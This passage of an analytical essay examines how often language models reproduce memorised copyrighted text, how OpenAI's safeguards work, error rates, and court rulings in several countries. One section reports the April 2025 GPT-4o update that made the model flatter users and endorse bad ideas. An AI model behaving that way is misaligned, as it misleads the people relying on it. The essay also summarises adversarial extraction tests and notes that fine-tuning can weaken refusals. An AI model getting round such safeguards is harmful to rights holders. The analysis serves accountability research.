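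copies per conversation = share of conversations that could draw out a memorised passage × chance that the model writes it × chance that the filter lets it through

Two models can be indistinguishable from their logs even if one recites memorised articles fifty times as readily as the other. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 could draw out a memorised article, the first model recites it half the time, and the filter stops 80% of the copies. One copy then gets through per million conversations. The rate is the same if one conversation in 2,000 could draw out an article, the second model recites it 1% of the time, and the filter works equally well.

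This is why copying can be very rare in ordinary use even though researchers have extracted long passages. Experts in the lawsuits ran such tests too, and OpenAI summarises several of them. In one, the company's own expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 answers. But even if those answers were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of about 44 per million, far above the rate in the logs.

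He also used adversarial prompts on 19 articles, one from each outlet, and recovered 2.3% of their content on average after more than 9,400 prompts. Experts for the publishers used over 250 million prompts and had access to some models that aren't open to the public. They obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those. The publishers' lawsuit covers 10.8 million articles, so a share just under 2.6% could mean that the models output some text from more than a quarter of a million articles, though OpenAI presents these numbers as small.

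For books, OpenAI reports that the authors' expert submitted more than 5.3 million prompts, nearly all containing passages from the books with an instruction to continue them. The longest continuous copy was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*. No ordinary reader would get that text this way, and the passage is only 0.62% of the novel, but it confirms that the words were in the weights of at least one model.

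GPT-4o, one of the models in the case, is also the model from which Liu's team recovered long passages of Atwood's writing after fine-tuning. Fine-tuned versions run through the API, so even if a customer's product had copied whole pages, the sampled conversations would not contain them.

### Which safeguard did the work

OpenAI says it protects against copying in four ways. It removes duplicate passages from the training text, which it began doing by 2019 with GPT-2 and later extended to near-duplicates and often-quoted phrases. It discourages memorisation during training, for instance by not returning to an excerpt until the model has gone through the rest of the data. It also trains the finished model to recognise and refuse requests for copyrighted text, and it runs an output filter. OpenAI calls the refusal training enormously successful, citing its internal evaluations.

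The company says the first three aren't enough because nothing in pretraining lets a model distinguish a common idiom or the Gettysburg Address from a much-quoted passage of a recent novel, since each is text that keeps recurring. The same limitation follows from the loss formula, and here a developer concedes it in court.

The filter is a Bloom filter, a compact table for checking whether a stretch of text belongs to a stored set. It never misses an exact match but occasionally reports a false one. OpenAI considered it infeasible to check answers against all its training data, so it stored only sequences that its own tests had found the model more likely to output. The filter does not protect passages that those tests missed.

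Logs from before the filter existed may show what it adds. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI in March to produce 88 million of them. With the original 20 million, they make 108 million, exactly the size of the set in which the authors' side found 31 copies. If that is how the larger set was formed, copying of these books was no more common without the filter than with it. The comparison is rough, because different experts did the counting, perhaps by different rules, but it suggests that the rate is low mainly because few people ask ChatGPT to recite a novel, or because the model already declined to.

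Although a court may not need to know which protection worked, a developer does, because a customer who retrains the model can weaken its refusals but not a filter that OpenAI runs.

### Errors of fact in ordinary use

The publishers also wanted the logs to study how often ChatGPT made things up and attributed them to their papers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. That measurement would be valuable because developers mostly choose the questions in their own tests.

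OpenAI's closest equivalent is in its *GPT-5 System Card*, from August 2025. The company took prompts typical of ChatGPT's traffic, let the models search the web, and had another model check the claims in their answers.

| Model, with web search | Claims containing an error | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5, answering directly | 9.6% | 11.6% |
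| GPT-5, thinking first | 4.5% | 4.8% |

On SimpleQA, a set of questions chosen because an earlier model got them wrong, the thinking version of GPT-5 was wrong about 40% of the time without search. The earlier figure covers everyday requests with a search engine, and this one covers hard questions answered from memory, so neither is GPT-5's overall error rate. A company that promised an error rate "under 5%" would have to say which of the two it meant. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since, so these numbers are more useful for showing how much error rates vary between tasks than for judging today's products. Newer models' error rates also varied widely in the tests by Hu and colleagues.

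The error rate also depends on whether claims or answers are counted. If each claim had an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 20 claims would contain at least one error 60% of the time. OpenAI's 4.8% is much lower because it covers only major errors, which requires a judgment about what is major.

Even the best of these error rates, one answer in twenty with a serious mistake, is tens of thousands of times higher than the copying rate of one conversation in a million. The products, units and methods differ, but no plausible correction for those differences would close the gap. A filter can block a list of known passages, but nobody has a list of all false statements for it to block.

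### The April 2025 rollback

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse bad ideas, and three days later the company began to withdraw it. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is one of the few detailed descriptions of preference training going wrong in a widely used product.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, as the experiments on preference data suggest. These preferences came from an enormous number of users, so a shortage of labels was not the problem.

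The new version scored well on standard evaluations, and users who tried it in a limited comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI did not test for sycophancy when deciding whether to release a model. It released the version based on the scores and the user comparison, and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI's record on the three conditions for accountability is mixed. It had no stated standard for flattery and had not measured how often it occurred, and an ordinary update changed the behaviour. But it found a probable cause within about a week and restored the earlier model in about a day. Most faults in pretraining would take longer to diagnose and fix. Restoring an earlier version works when the fault is new, but it would not remove a memorised phone number, because the earlier version would have memorised it too.

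### American copyright rulings

US law permits some copying without a licence as fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. A use with a new purpose counts as transformative, which favours the defendant. Two federal judges in California have applied this test to training on books, and the background to both cases included safeguards against copying.

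In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled the case for $1.5 billion. The company had placed software between the model and its users to block infringing output. The authors who sued did not claim that any such output had reached a user, so Alsup did not have to decide how well the software worked. He wrote that this would have been a different case if users had received infringing output.

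Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer. On the evidence before him, nobody could get Llama to produce more than about 50 tokens of any plaintiff's book, even with prompts designed to extract the text. He said that the plaintiffs had lost because they presented too little evidence, and that other authors might win by proving harm to the market for their books.

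Extraction tests found that Llama 3.1 had hardly memorised Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, unlike the first Harry Potter novel. Chhabria's case concerned only thirteen authors' books, so his finding may be right for those plaintiffs, but it would have been badly wrong as a statement about Llama as a whole.

In May 2025, the US Copyright Office addressed the question more generally in a pre-publication report, which does not bind any court. It wrote that the amount of copying weighs less heavily against a developer who effectively limits the output of protected text, and that a model's weights may contain a copy of a work if the model has memorised enough of it. The Office rejected the claim that commercial training on vast numbers of works is always fair use. The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the official responsible shortly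 after publication.

Under that approach, safeguards help only if they are effective, and the Office did not specify how little copying that requires. A developer can't tell from the report whether safeguards that let through one copied passage per million conversations would qualify, or whether a model that recites text after fine-tuning can be said to have effective safeguards.

### London, Munich and Delhi

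European courts have disagreed about whether memorised text in a model is a copy. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, decided on 4 November 2025, the High Court in London held that an image model was not an "infringing copy" under British law because it did not store the photographs it had learned from. Getty had dropped its claim about the model's output during the trial, after Stability added a safeguard that blocked the prompts in question, so the judge did not assess that claim. Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

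A week later the Munich Regional Court decided *GEMA v. OpenAI* the other way. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple requests. The court held that lyrics a model can reproduce are present in its weights, and that this counts as a copy under copyright law. It also held OpenAI responsible for the output, rather than the user who typed the request. The judgment was open to appeal.

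The German ruling locates the copy in the model's weights, and post-training mostly leaves it there. If higher courts agree, a perfect refusal rate would not be a complete defence in Germany, because the copy would exist even if nobody saw it. The American count is also narrow, because an expert who searched the logs for news articles and novels would not have found song lyrics, which people often ask chatbots for.

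The Indian news agency ANI asked the Delhi High Court to stop OpenAI from using its articles while its case continued, and Judge Amit Bansal refused in an interim ruling in 2026. The Decoder reports that ANI had told ChatGPT to reproduce articles "exactly" and still could not show the judge one verbatim copy. Most of the articles dated from August and September 2024, after the models' training data ended. Bansal thought any similarities came from web search.

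The test was therefore a poor one for memorisation, since no model can reproduce an article it was not trained on. Bansal left open whether OpenAI's models store training text and said the court would return to the question. He also took the provisional view that training falls under an Indian exception for private use and research, provided the developer obtained its copies lawfully.

When a model copies an article through web search rather than from memory, the article is in its input, so the model or the surrounding software can compare the answer with it directly. OpenAI says that ChatGPT limits how many words from any one source may appear in an answer. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told Stein that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing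 them in answers probably was not.

### Testing under realistic conditions

Stein has to decide what weight to give to text that the model produced only under pressure. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) argues that a court should judge how transformative a model is by its outputs under realistic conditions. Sag teaches law at Emory University and filed as an outside adviser to the court. More broadly, he argues that technical copying which does not carry an author's expression to a new audience does not replace the original, and is fair use unless it significantly harms the market. He wrote that he supports neither side, though OpenAI included him in a published selection of 20 filings in favour of fair use.

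There is precedent for this view. The appeals court that covers New York approved Google's book search in 2015, even though researchers working for the plaintiffs had extracted 16% of a book through its short previews. OpenAI contrasts that with the 4.4% that the publishers' experts recovered from the average affected article. It argues that a chatbot should not lose over a smaller yield that took more effort to extract. OpenAI has also tried to find out how the *Times* obtained the copied articles in its original complaint. In March it asked Wang for the prompts that the newspaper's consultant had used, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

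Sag's standard seems right for estimating harm to the market. A reader who has to paste half a chapter into the prompt already owns the book, and the average author loses nothing to an attack that costs more than buying the novel.

It is less convincing as a test of whether safeguards are adequate. What counts as realistic depends on who uses the model and on what terms, and both change. Google kept its scans on its own machines, and no customer could retrain the preview system. OpenAI has sold fine-tuning as an ordinary service, and Meta gives its weights away. Adapting a model to a company's own writing is a realistic use, and it is close to what Liu's team did. A court that looked only at consumer conversations might seem to approve other products it had not examined.

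Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that the court must judge each act of copying separately, beginning with the download of books from a pirate library. On that view, a harmless chatbot can't excuse the download, whatever its refusal rate or filters. Sag disagrees, and considers the dubious source under market harm. Alsup's decision to separate the pirated library from the training is closer to the plaintiffs' position. The plaintiffs also place more weight on competition from machine-written books than on reproduced passages, and a safeguard against verbatim copying doesn't prevent that competition.

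OpenAI argues that training is fair partly because copied output is rare, but adds in a footnote that any particular answer resembling an article would need a separate analysis. Stein could accept both points, which would make training lawful but leave OpenAI answerable for each of the 24 passages.

Stein had not ruled by 11 November 2026, when Hendrix said the judge would take up the question soon. Stein had just accepted 56 outside briefs, and the US Department of Justice had backed OpenAI on fair use in September. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties ask for 3 week extension in OpenAI MDL litigation* (2026) had already called a decision in 2026 less likely after the parties asked to extend the exchange of briefs to 6 November.

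### False statements about people

Courts have had fewer chances to consider false statements, and two of their decisions treat safeguards very differently. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and received the false answer that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. A Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025.

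Judge Tracie Cason found that no reasonable reader would have taken the claim as fact in these circumstances, because ChatGPT warned its users that it could be wrong and the journalist soon established that the claim was false. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, given its warnings and its efforts to reduce errors, or that he had suffered any damage.

The court was deciding whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care, so OpenAI did not have to state how often ChatGPT accuses innocent people, or show that it could trace this accusation to a cause and correct it. The court counted the warning in OpenAI's favour, although a warning does not make answers more accurate. A developer could therefore win every case of this kind without meeting any of the three conditions for accountability.

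The Munich Regional Court has since been stricter with Google, holding it directly liable for false claims in the AI summaries above its search results. According to The Decoder, the court reasoned that the summaries are Google's own content, not a list of other people's pages. Search engines therefore can't rely on the limited liability they have for ordinary results. The same reasoning could apply to OpenAI, because ChatGPT also writes its own summaries of pages it finds. OpenAI would then be liable for a false sentence even if it had trained the model with great care.
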